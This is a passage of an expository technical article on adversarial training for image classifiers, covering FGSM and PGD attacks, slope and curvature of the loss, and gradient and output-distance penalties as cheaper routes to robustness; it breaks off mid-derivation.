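# Output-Distance Penalties as a Proxy for Input Smoothness in Adversarial Training

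## Adversarial training and the loss around an input

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, neural networks that sort pictures into categories. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a photograph by about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet, a leading classifier of the time, then put the photograph in a different category, although a person would see no change.

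Adversarial training is the most widely studied defence against adversarial examples. Developers generate altered inputs during training and teach the model to label those correctly too. The method works better when the model's error varies smoothly between an input and nearby points. Output-distance penalties encourage this smoothness with little extra computation by increasing the training loss whenever the model responds differently to two nearly identical inputs.

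### The epsilon-ball

The perturbation budget, ε (epsilon), is the largest change that an attacker may make to an input. Researchers mostly measure the change with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel value. The epsilon-ball around an input is the set of all inputs within ε of it. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this set is a box, because each pixel value can change by up to ε in either direction, independently of the others.

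The usual test bed is CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. Each photograph is 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total. Colour values run from 0 to 255, and the attacker may usually change each one by at most 8, a budget written as 8/255. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, still train at 8/255 on CIFAR-10, and use 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of much larger photographs.

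Changing one pixel value by 8 levels out of 255 is harmless, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and small changes to all of them can add up. Goodfellow and colleagues showed this with a single weighted sum. If the sum has $n$ inputs and its weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign changes the sum by $\epsilon m n$. For a CIFAR-10 image with $\epsilon = 8/255$, that is about $96m$, whereas changing one value from black to full brightness would change the sum by only about $m$.

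### Logits, softmax and the loss

The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class. These scores are the logits, $z_1, \dots, z_K$ for $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities, and the cross-entropy loss measures how little probability the correct class $y$ received:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

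Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first class is correct, the loss is 0.41, and if the third is correct, it is 2.41.

Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* that adding the same number to every logit leaves this loss unchanged, but multiplying every logit by the same number changes it. Multiplying the logits above by ten doesn't alter the order of the classes or the model's decisions, but it raises the first class's probability to 0.99995 and reduces its loss almost to zero. The input gradient, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to each input value, also shrinks towards zero, so an attacker who relies on it has very little to guide the attack.

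### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training picks the weights θ that make the average loss small. Adversarial training picks the weights that make the average *worst-case* loss small, where the worst case for each image is the point in its epsilon-ball with the highest loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as a min-max problem:

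$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \left[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \right].$$

Here $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label and δ the perturbation. The inner maximisation attacks the current model, and the outer minimisation trains it. If the whole expression were close to zero, no perturbation within the budget would fool the model on typical images.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) note in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that the inner maximization problem is NP-hard, so researchers approximate the solution. Mądry and colleagues gave a reason to think that approximation is good enough. For individual images, they ran a gradient attack from 100,000 random starting points in the epsilon-ball. The runs ended at many different points, but the loss was nearly the same at all of them. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that an isolated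 point with much higher loss could still exist, though attackers who use only gradients would struggle to find it.

Danskin's theorem implies that developers can approach the outer problem by finding the worst perturbation, then updating the weights on the perturbed image as if it were ordinary training data. The theorem assumes a smooth loss and an exact maximum, and neither holds for real networks, but Mądry and colleagues found that the worst-case training loss still fell steadily.

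### One step or many

The fast gradient sign method, or FGSM, is the cheapest way to approximate the inner problem. Goodfellow and colleagues derived it by pretending that the loss is a straight-line function of the input. Write $g$ for the input gradient at $x$. Then

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i.$$

Each $\delta_i$ appears in its own term and can lie anywhere between −ε and ε. The best choice for each is therefore the full budget, in the direction in which the loss rises:

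$$\delta_{\text{FGSM}} = \epsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g).$$

On the straight-line assumption, this raises the loss by $\epsilon \sum_i |g_i|$, and no other perturbation in the ball does better.

Projected gradient descent, or PGD, drops the assumption that one gradient describes the whole ball. It takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. In the CIFAR-10 set-up of Huang and colleagues, with ten steps of 2/255, the attack runs as follows:

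1. Start at the image, or (as Mądry and colleagues do) at a random point in its epsilon-ball.
2. Run the model forward on the current point to get the loss, then backward to get the input gradient there.
3. Move every pixel value by 2/255 in the direction of the gradient's sign.
4. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8/255 from the original image or has left the valid pixel range. This is the "projection".
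5. Go back to step 2, until ten moves are complete.

Step 2 takes nearly all the computation. Each attack step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, roughly the same computation as an ordinary training update. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore count training with $K$-step PGD as about $K+1$ times the computation of ordinary training, with $K$ passes to build the attack and one to update the weights. Ten-step PGD thus takes about eleven times the computation of ordinary training, and FGSM about twice. The measured ratio is a little lower. In their comparison on CIFAR-10, a 7-step PGD model took 5,418 minutes to train and an ordinary model took 780, a factor of about seven rather than eight. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, timed both kinds of adversarial training on the same smaller network and got 6,954 seconds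 for PGD and 1,996 for FGSM. Much of the work on smoothness is an attempt to get PGD's robustness with less computation.

### Slope and curvature

Whether FGSM is good enough depends on what the loss does between the image and the edge of the ball. The second-order Taylor expansion makes this precise:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \underbrace{\sum_i g_i \delta_i}_{\text{slope}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i,j} H_{ij}\,\delta_i \delta_j}_{\text{curvature}}.$$

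The first term is the loss on the unaltered image. The slope term contains the input gradient $g$ and measures how steeply the loss rises as the input moves away from $x$. The curvature term contains the matrix $H$ of second derivatives and measures how the gradient changes over that move. FGSM uses the slope term but not the curvature term.

A made-up image with two pixel values shows how badly FGSM can fail. Choose units so that ε = 1, let the gradient be (1, 1), and let the only curvature be $H_{12} = H_{21} = -3$. The change in loss is then $\delta_1 + \delta_2 - 3\delta_1\delta_2$. Both slopes are positive, so FGSM picks δ = (1, 1), which changes the loss by 1 + 1 − 3 = −1 and leaves it lower than on the original image. The corner (1, −1) raises it by 3. Li and Spratling (2022), in *Understanding and combating robust overfitting via input loss landscape analysis and regularization*,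 describe this situation in general terms. The signs that most increase the gradient term differ from those that most increase the curvature term, so no perturbation can maximise both, and a good attack has to accept a smaller increase from the gradient term.

PGD does better here if it starts from a sensible point. From (0.5, 0), the sign of the gradient is (+, −), and four steps of 0.25 take the perturbation to (1, −1). From exactly (0, 0), the same procedure alternates between (0.25, 0.25) and (0.5, 0.5) and never raises the loss by more than about 0.31. That failure comes from the example's perfect symmetry, but it illustrates why a random start is useful.

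Andriushchenko and Flammarion state that if the curvature term is zero throughout the ball, the gradient is the same everywhere in it and FGSM finds the true worst point. This condition is sufficient but not necessary. In logistic regression, a classifier with a single weighted sum, the loss is curved but the signs of the gradient never change, and Goodfellow and colleagues show that FGSM is exact there too. On handwritten 3s and 7s, with ε = 0.25 on a 0-to-1 scale, FGSM raised such a model's error rate from 1.6% to 99%. FGSM has no such guarantee on deep networks, so the practical question there is how close to linear the loss is.

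The largest possible slope term grows in proportion to the budget ε and the largest possible curvature term in proportion to ε², so raising the budget from 2/255 to 8/255 multiplies the first by 4 and the second by 16. This fits Mądry and colleagues' observation that at small budgets, but not large ones, FGSM often ends up near the point that PGD reaches.

The expansion assumes that the loss has second derivatives everywhere. Most of these networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive inputs unchanged, so their loss has kinks where those derivatives don't exist. Li and Spratling therefore tested their conclusions about curvature experimentally on ReLU networks and found that the measure still tracked changes in the loss surface.

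### Accuracy under attack, and three ways it misleads

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a model labels correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still labels correctly under attack. In Shafahi and colleagues' experiments, an ordinarily trained network had a clean accuracy of 95.01% and a robust accuracy of 0.00% against 20-step PGD at 8/255. A network trained with 7-step PGD had 87.25% and 45.84%.

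Robust accuracy depends on the attack used to measure it, and a weak attack makes a model look more robust than it is. Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network scored 48.35% against 10-step PGD, 46.31% against 50-step PGD and 44.33% against AutoAttack. AutoAttack, the standard test, is Croce and Hein's combination of four attacks that need no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that set their own step size. One maximizes the cross-entropy loss, and the other maximizes a loss that does not change when the logits are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, uses only the model's outputs, without gradients. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models, robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for nearly all of them, and by more than 10% for 13.

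*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) collected the 98 CIFAR-10 models on the RobustBench leaderboard that are defended against perturbations of up to 8/255. On average, they have 87.49% clean accuracy and 53.44% accuracy under AutoAttack. The most robust model has 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% under AutoAttack.

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients give an attacker no useful direction even though adversarial examples exist nearby. One example is the nearly vanished gradient of a model with very large logits. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) warn that a model with masked gradients looks robust to PGD but can be broken by other attacks.

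Catastrophic overfitting, named by Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) in *Fast is better than free*, is a sudden collapse during FGSM training. Within one or a few epochs (passes through the training data), accuracy against multi-step attacks drops to about zero while accuracy against FGSM stays high or even jumps. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) had already explained how this could happen. A model can get a low loss on FGSM's examples either by resisting perturbations or by having a loss so sharply curved near each image that FGSM produces harmless examples. Training can therefore create the −3 in the two-pixel image above.

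Robust overfitting is slower and also affects PGD training. Robust accuracy keeps rising on training images while it falls on test images. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found that a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 model's robust test error fell to 43.2% partway through training, then rose to 51.4% by the end.

### Comparing two nearby points

In the Taylor expansion, worst-case loss is the clean loss plus whatever an attacker can gain from slope and curvature, so a training term that shrinks either of them should help. Li and Spratling point out that adversarial training already does some of this implicitly, because minimising the loss at $x+\delta$ also penalises the slope and curvature terms that $\delta$ exploits. This effect is smaller when the training attack is weak, and sharp curvature weakens attacks that use little compute.

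Adding slope and curvature to the training objective explicitly is the obvious remedy. For curvature it is a daunting one: for a single CIFAR-10 image, $H$ has more than nine million entries. Li and Spratling describe the usual way around the problem, which is to take a second point $x'$ in the epsilon-ball, the neighbour, and penalise the distance between the model's outputs at the two points. In its simplest form the training objective becomes

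$$L(x+\delta, y; \theta) + \lambda \, D\big(f(x), f(x')\big),$$

where $f$ gives the model's output, usually its logits, $D$ measures how far apart two outputs are, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the loss rises steeply or bends sharply between $x$ and $x'$, the outputs at the two points will usually differ, and training then works to close the gap. Given the neighbour, the penalty itself needs no second derivatives, only a forward pass at each of the two points.

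## Kinds of smoothness, and the cost of penalising derivatives directly

Researchers use "smooth" for at least four properties of a model's response inside the epsilon-ball: small slope, low curvature, local constancy and local linearity. A model can have some of these without others, and not all of them help stop an attacker, so it matters which one a training penalty produces.

### Four definitions

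The definitions concern a single number $f(x)$ that the model computes from an image. It can be the loss or the margin, which is the correct class's logit minus the highest of the other logits. The margin is convenient for examples because the model is correct when $f(x) > 0$, and the attacker succeeds by finding a perturbation $\delta$ in the ball with $f(x+\delta) \le 0$.

- Small slope, also called a local Lipschitz bound: $\|\nabla f(x+\delta)\|_1 \le K$ everywhere in the ball, where $\|\cdot\|_1$ adds up the absolute values of the gradient's entries. Between any two points in the ball, $f$ then changes by at most $K$ times their ℓ∞ distance.
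- Low curvature: everywhere in the ball, the matrix of second derivatives satisfies $|u^\top H u| \le C$ for every direction $u$ whose entries lie between −1 and 1.
- Local constancy: the largest value of $|f(x+\delta) - f(x)|$ in the ball is small.
- Local linearity: the largest value of $|f(x+\delta) - f(x) - \delta^\top \nabla f(x)|$ in the ball is small. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) calls this value $\gamma(\epsilon, x)$. It is the worst error of the straight-line approximation behind FGSM.

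Small slope implies local constancy, because $f$ can't move by more than $K\epsilon$. It also implies local linearity, since the true change and the straight-line prediction are both at most $K\epsilon$ and so differ by at most $2K\epsilon$. Low curvature implies local linearity, because Taylor's theorem gives $\gamma \le \tfrac{1}{2}C\epsilon^2$. Local linearity implies local constancy only if the slope at the image is small as well. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* proves this for the loss:

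$$|f(x+\delta) - f(x)| \le |\delta^\top \nabla f(x)| + \gamma(\epsilon, x).$$

The reverse implications fail, and three one-dimensional functions illustrate why. Each has a margin of 1 at the image, and the budget is the usual 8/255, about 0.031.

| Margin at distance δ from the image | Largest change in the ball | Slope at the image | Largest curvature | γ | Robust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 + 50\delta$ | 1.57 | 50 | 0 | 0 | No |
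| $1 + 0.01\sin(1000\delta)$ | 0.01 | 10 | 10,000 | 0.31 | Yes |
| 1, dropping to −1 beyond δ = 0.03 | 2 | 0 | unbounded at the step | 2 | No |

The steep line is perfectly linear, with no curvature at all, and the attacker reaches zero at δ = −0.02.

The rapid sine wave scores badly on derivative measures, with a slope that reaches 10 and a curvature that reaches 10,000. But its value never varies by more than 0.02, so no perturbation, however large, changes the decision. Its γ is large only because the tangent at the image is steep and quickly moves away from the curve. At a crest, where the tangent is flat, γ is just 0.02, though the curvature is still 10,000.

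The plateau is the worrying case because the ball still contains an adversarial example even though every derivative at the image is zero. A penalty computed only at the image therefore has nothing to reduce, and an attacker who starts there gets no direction from the gradient.

### What slope and curvature guarantee

Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, gave the first formal lower bounds on how far an attacker must move a particular input to change the decision. For two classes, the bound says that the perturbation has size at least

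$$\max_{R>0} \min\left\{R,\; \frac{f(x)}{\max_{\|\gamma\|\le R}\|\nabla f(x+\gamma)\|}\right\}.$$

For any radius $R$, the bound is the smaller of $R$ and the margin divided by the steepest slope within $R$. For the steep line this gives 1/50 = 0.02, which is exactly right. For the sine wave it gives 0.1, more than three times the budget. For the plateau (with the step replaced by a very steep ramp, since the theorem needs derivatives), the best choice is $R = 0.03$, just short of the drop. The bound handles the plateau correctly because it uses the steepest slope in a region, whereas a penalty at the image would use the slope at one point.

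Searching a region for its steepest slope takes a lot of computation, so *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks* (Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft, 2020) replaces that slope with the slope at the image plus $R/2$ times the largest curvature nearby. The steep line still gets 0.02. The sine wave gets about 0.013, less than half the budget, even though it is completely robust. A small slope and low curvature together are enough for robustness, but a model can be robust without either.

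Even when the slope at the image is fixed, curvature greatly affects how far an attacker must move to cause a mistake. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, approximated the loss as a quadratic and bounded the ℓ2 distance to the nearest adversarial example. In one dimension, suppose the slope is 1 and the loss must rise by 1 before the model makes a mistake. Without curvature, the attacker must move a distance of 1. With an upward curvature of 4 the distance is 0.5, and with a curvature of 12 it is a third.

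The norm of the Hessian depends on the scale of the function, so it can't be used alone to compare the curvature of two models. Multiplying $f$ by ten multiplies its gradient and its Hessian by ten, just as multiplying the logits changed the loss without changing any decision. *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks* (Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2022) therefore divides the norm of the Hessian by the norm of the gradient. This matters for robust models because they have small gradients, and small gradients tend to come with small Hessians whether or not the function is closer to linear.

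### Penalising the input gradient

The input gradient is the cheapest derivative to penalise. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) explain in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* why doing so should help. FGSM's first-order gain is ε times the ℓ1 norm of the input gradient, and under an ℓ2 budget the ℓ2 norm takes its place. If training averages the loss on an image and on its FGSM version, the same approximation gives

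$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[L(x) + L(x+\delta_{\text{FGSM}})\big] \approx L(x) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{2}\,\|\nabla_x L(x)\|_1.$$

So for a small enough budget, FGSM training already is a gradient penalty.

The explicit penalty is much older than adversarial examples. Drucker and Le Cun (1992) introduced it in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation* to help networks do better on new data, because they thought that a small change in the input should not change the output. Varga, Csiszárik and Zombori (2017) recount in *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* that the two had to work out the derivatives by hand and could only try the idea on networks with two hidden layers. Several groups later reinvented the penalty without knowing of the original.

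Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, took it up as a defence. Their objective is the cross-entropy loss plus the squared ℓ2 norm of its input gradient:

$$L(x, y; \theta) + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L(x, y; \theta)\|_2^2.$$

They trained a small convolutional network on each of three sets of simple images: handwritten digits (MNIST), photographed house numbers (SVHN) and letters in assorted fonts (notMNIST). For each set, they picked the λ that worked best against FGSM examples made on another model, as long as accuracy on ordinary images stayed at 97% or more of its usual level. The resulting networks resisted FGSM examples transferred from other models very well. Adversarial training was sometimes slightly better at budgets up to 0.3, the budget used in training, but the gradient penalty generally did better above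 that.

However, the networks seemed vulnerable to white-box attacks, in which the attacker uses the target model's own gradients. Resistance to adversarial examples transferred from other models is a weak form of robustness. FGSM is also a weak attack, so these results are little evidence of how the penalty would perform against PGD.

Varga and colleagues discuss the more basic plateau objection, that a network could make its gradient small at every training image and still change sharply in between. They report that stochastic gradient descent, the standard training algorithm, doesn't find such solutions in their real and synthetic tasks, and that the penalty improves accuracy, most of all when training data are scarce. These results are much more reassuring about ordinary test images than about attacks, because a narrow step beside an image hardly affects average accuracy, but an attacker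 looks for such steps.

### Double backpropagation, pass by pass

Training on a gradient penalty means differentiating an input gradient again, this time with respect to the weights. Etmann (2019) sets out the procedure in *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation*:

1. In the forward pass, the computer runs the image through the layers to get the loss, and stores what each layer produced.
2. In the backward pass, it works from the loss back to the image. This gives the input gradient, and the penalty is the squared norm of that gradient.
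3. In the backward-backward pass, it differentiates the penalty through the operations of step 2 in reverse order, so it travels from the image to the output again.
4. In the forward-backward pass, it differentiates through the operations of step 1, from the output back to the first layer, and assembles the gradient for the weights.

Steps 1 and 2 together act as one network of twice the depth, and steps 3 and 4 are ordinary backpropagation through it. The smallest possible example has one hidden unit, $f(x) = v\,\phi(wx + b)$, where φ is the activation function. Its input gradient is $g = v w\,\phi'(wx+b)$, and the derivative of the penalty $g^2$ with respect to the weight $w$ is

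$$2g\,\big[\,v\,\phi'(wx+b) + v w x\,\phi''(wx+b)\,\big].$$

The first term arises because step 2 multiplies by $w$. The second arises because $w$ also affects the input to φ in step 1, and it contains the second derivative of the activation. With ReLU, $\phi''$ is zero wherever it exists, so the second term vanishes, as does the whole derivative with respect to the bias $b$. The penalty jumps from $v^2w^2$ to zero when the unit switches off, but its gradient doesn't indicate how close the jump is.

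Etmann counts linear operations, the multiplications by a layer's weights that take up most of the computing time. A network with $L$ layers needs $2L-1$ of them for ordinary training and $4L-1$ with the gradient penalty. For 18 layers, the penalty roughly doubles the count, from 35 to 71.

The computation is this small only because the loss is a single number. Penalising the gradients of all $C$ class outputs separately repeats most of the work $C$ times. With 18 layers and ten classes, the penalty alone takes 548 operations. Etmann found a shortcut for ReLU-type networks that cuts this to 395, still more than eleven times as many as an ordinary update takes.

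### Why the full Hessian is out of reach

Penalising slope does not directly constrain curvature, and penalising curvature is far harder. An ImageNet image at the usual 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries and would fill roughly 90 gigabytes at four bytes per entry. Training would then require differentiating all of those entries with respect to the weights.

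Most methods rely on multiplying the Hessian by a vector without writing out the matrix, which takes about as much computation as backpropagation. Mustafa and colleagues search for the direction in which the Hessian stretches a vector most, and penalise the size of the result. Their search takes ten steps for every wrong class, so a ten-class problem needs 90 steps per image at each weight update. They tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of small clothing images. It beat a pure slope penalty on both, but on Fashion-MNIST it was worse than adversarial training at all but the largest perturbation budgets. Srinivas and colleagues note that training on an estimate of the Hessian's norm means chaining the model's whole computation at least three times. They avoid this by building the network from layers in which a few trainable numbers cap the curvature, and penalising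 those numbers.

A ReLU network divides the input space into regions, and within each region its logits are an exactly linear function of the image. The Hessian of the logits is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when the function bends sharply at the borders between regions. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point this out and instead measure how much the gradient changes over a finite distance.

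Another way to save work is to estimate only the Laplacian, the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. On its own, this would miss the curvature in the previous section's two-pixel example, which was all in the off-diagonal entries. Kozyra and Reinert (2026), in *TASER*, penalise the Laplacian together with the slope in the direction in which training data become more common. They prove that, under some regularity conditions, the average of this squared penalty equals the average squared size of the whole Hessian plus a weighted gradient term. The gradient term can be negative for some data distributions, so a small total doesn't always mean low curvature. They also offer a version that drops the Laplacian and needs only first derivatives of the model.

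### Smooth activations rescue the gradient penalty

For years the gradient penalty had a poor reputation on large image datasets. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) argue in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that the culprit was ReLU. They took Swin-B, a vision transformer with smooth activations that already classified ImageNet well, and trained it for 100 epochs on

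$$0.8\,L(x,y) + 1.2\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\,\|\nabla_x L(x,y)\|_1,$$

with ε = 4/255 and σ = 0.225, a constant that accounts for how the images are rescaled. The model never saw a perturbed image. The comparison is with leading adversarial training, which used three-step PGD at 4/255.

| Training | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack, 1/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
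| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 |

The penalty reaches 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count five passes per batch for the penalty, compared with two for ordinary training and eight for PGD. Etmann also counts about five passes for a penalty that can't reuse the ordinary backward pass.

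One experiment isolated the effect of the activation function by replacing the ReLU units in a ResNet-50, an older convolutional network, with GELU or SiLU, both smooth functions of similar shape. All versions were fine-tuned briefly, then trained with the gradient penalty and, separately, with adversarial training, using the same recipe. Under the gradient penalty, accuracy against AutoAttack was 6.82% with ReLU, 30.00% with GELU and 30.58% with SiLU. Under adversarial training, the same three networks scored 31.60%, 32.64% and 33.40%. Replacing ReLU with a smooth function therefore raised accuracy by 23 to 24 points under the gradient penalty, but only one to two points under adversarial training. This makes sense because adversarial training uses the input gradient only to build an example and does not differentiate it again.

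Etmann and Varga et al. had both concluded that the jumps in a ReLU network's penalty do little harm in practice. Etmann argued that averaging over a batch smooths them out, but he demonstrated this on a tiny network fitted to a sine curve. The ResNet-50 experiment is a much better guide to image models with a penalty strong enough to compete with PGD. Besides smooth activations, training needed two things to avoid crashing: an adaptive optimiser, which adjusts the step size for each weight, and a very low learning rate at the start.

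The robustness does not appear to come from gradient masking. Adversarial examples transferred from the PGD-trained model were weaker than direct attacks, leaving 63.59% accuracy compared with 54% under 100-step PGD, and doubling the number of attack iterations in AutoAttack lowered accuracy by only another 0.02 points. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with a smaller network, the penalty gave 39.60% accuracy against AutoAttack and 77.74% clean accuracy, while three-step PGD training gave 42.05% and 69.81%. That PGD baseline is fairly weak, about two points below Pan and Yao's PGD-trained network.

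The gap that remains on ImageNet looks like a mild version of the plateau problem. At the images, the two robust Swin models have nearly identical smoothness. The average gradient norm is 0.31 for both, and the average Hessian norm is 0.79 with the penalty and 0.75 with PGD, compared with about a million for the ordinary model. Penalising slope therefore also reduced curvature, even though the objective has no second-derivative term. Along the path of an attack, however, the gradient and curvature of the penalised model grow faster than those of the PGD-trained model, and its loss ends up higher. Unlike the penalty, which acts only at the image, adversarial training acts on points away from it.

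Training with direct penalties also remains slower than ordinary training. *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* (2026) reports a roughly fourfold slowdown in its own experiments, more than the factor of 2.5 for the Swin model. *Layer-wise Derivative Controlled Networks* (2026) avoids double backpropagation by carrying derivatives along with the forward pass and penalising their size at each layer. In general, though, carrying derivatives forward is efficient only for a few input directions at a time, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072.

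*Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) penalises the change in the model's final prediction instead of the input gradient, so each weight update takes one forward and one backward pass instead of adversarial training's PGD loop. Its approximation describes only the linear region that contains the image, whereas PGD can cross into the next region. If the plateau's step is beyond the border of that first region, the penalty would miss it.

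## How a distance between two points stands in for a derivative

A derivative is the change in a function between two points, divided by the distance between them, in the limit as the points move together. A training penalty can instead keep the points a finite distance apart. It then needs only the model's response at each point, but it no longer measures exactly the slope at the image, because the change also reflects how the slope varies between the points. The degree to which the penalty controls slope and curvature depends on what it compares.

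### What a small gradient guarantees

Finlay and Oberman (2019), in *Scaleable Input Gradient Regularization for Adversarial Robustness*, used this idea to train robust ImageNet models without double backpropagation. They started from the question of when a small gradient is enough for robustness. For that purpose they used the loss

$$\ell(x) = \max_{i \ne y} f_i(x) - f_y(x),$$

which is the margin with its sign reversed, so the model is correct as long as $\ell$ is below zero. The straight-line approximation of this loss has a worst error of

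$$\omega(\epsilon) = \sup_{x,\;\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} \big[\ell(x+\delta) - \ell(x) - \delta^\top \nabla \ell(x)\big].$$

This is close to the γ that defines local linearity, except that it counts only errors in the attacker's favour and takes the worst case over all images. For any perturbation within the budget,

$$\ell(x+\delta) \le \ell(x) + \epsilon\,\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_* + \omega(\epsilon),$$

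where $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the ℓ1 norm if the budget is an ℓ∞ budget. The attacker needs the left-hand side to reach zero. The nearest adversarial example is therefore at least ε away whenever

$$\frac{-\ell(x) - \omega(\epsilon)}{\|\nabla \ell(x)\|_*} \ge \epsilon.$$

So a large loss gap $-\ell(x)$, a small gradient and a small linearisation error are together enough for robustness. The steep line, $1 + 50\delta$, has a gap of 1 and no linearisation error, and the bound gives the correct distance of 0.02. The plateau has a gap of 1 and a gradient of zero, but its linearisation error is 2, so the bound gives no guarantee. For the rapid sine wave, with ω computed at that one image, the left-hand side is (1 − 0.31)/10 ≈ 0.069, more than twice the budget of 8/255, so the bound correctly shows that the sine wave is robust.

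Robustness depends on the loss gap as well as the slope. Dividing every logit by ten reduces the steep line's slope from 50 to 5, but it also shrinks the gap from 1 to 0.1, so the attacker still needs a perturbation of only 0.02. Finlay and Oberman explain one form of gradient masking this way. A defence that raises the softmax temperature makes gradients smaller but also shrinks the gap.

Ordinary training widens the gap and a gradient penalty handles the slope. Finlay and Oberman penalise the *squared* norm, and they derive it by letting the attacker move any distance $r$ at a cost of $r^2/2s$, where $s$ sets how cheap movement is. If the curvature is at most $C$, the attacker's best net gain is at most

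$$\max_r \Big[\, r\|\nabla\ell\|_* + \tfrac{1}{2}Cr^2 - \tfrac{r^2}{2s} \Big] = \frac{s}{2(1-sC)}\,\|\nabla\ell\|_*^2, \qquad s < 1/C.$$

Curvature therefore acts like a larger penalty weight. If the curvature is too high for the chosen $s$, the attacker's gain grows faster than the cost, and the derivation no longer holds.

### Two backward passes instead of double backpropagation

Training on the squared norm directly would require double backpropagation. Finlay and Oberman instead take a short step of length $h$ along the gradient and measure how much the loss changes:

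$$\frac{\big[\ell(x+hd) - \ell(x)\big]^2}{h^2} \approx \|g\|_2^2, \qquad g = \nabla_x \ell(x), \quad d = g/\|g\|_2.$$

Each weight update goes as follows:

1. Run the model forward and backward on the image to get the input gradient, and scale it to length one. If the gradient is zero, set $d$ to zero.
2. From here on, treat $d$ as a constant.
3. Run the model forward on the image and on its neighbour $x + hd$.
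4. Add the penalty to the loss and run one ordinary backward pass to the weights.

The penalty's gradient with respect to the weights is

$$\frac{2}{h^2}\big[\ell(x+hd) - \ell(x)\big]\big[\nabla_\theta \ell(x+hd) - \nabla_\theta \ell(x)\big],$$

and it contains only ordinary weight gradients at two inputs. Step 2 looks like cheating, since $d$ depends on the weights. But the finite difference approximates $d^\top \nabla_x \ell$, and $d$ always has length one. A small change in the weights can only turn $d$ sideways, at right angles to the gradient, and that leaves $d^\top \nabla_x\ell$ the same to first order.

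Under an ℓ∞ budget the direction becomes $d = \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell)/\sqrt{N}$ for $N$ input values. The penalty then approximates $\|\nabla_x\ell\|_1^2/N$.

Finlay and Oberman found the finite difference roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and roughly 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. In *Understanding Gradient Regularization in Deep Learning* (2022), Karakida, Takase and colleagues compared the two techniques for a related penalty on the gradient with respect to the weights. They calculated that a network with $L$ layers needs about $6L$ matrix multiplications with finite differences and $9L$ with double backpropagation. On ResNets, they measured a more than twofold speed-up, and the finite difference also needed less memory. Finite differences are also used beyond classifiers. *Adversarial Flow Models* (2025) uses them, with a step of 0.01, to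 train image generators against a second network that tries to tell real images from generated ones, because exact gradient penalties on that second network take too much computation.

The step size $h$ decides what the penalty measures. Finlay and Oberman used $h = 0.01$. On a CIFAR-10 image with values from 0 to 1, a sign step of that total length changes each of the 3,072 values by about 0.0002, compared with 0.031 for an attacker with a budget of 8/255. The neighbour is therefore very close to the image, and the method is nearly a pure slope penalty. Finlay and Oberman argue that it also discourages linearisation error, because the finite difference contains an error of up to $\omega(h)/h$ and training pushes down the total. However, expanding the difference gives

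$$\frac{\ell(x+hd)-\ell(x)}{h} = \|\nabla\ell\|_2 + \frac{h}{2}\,d^\top H d + \dots$$

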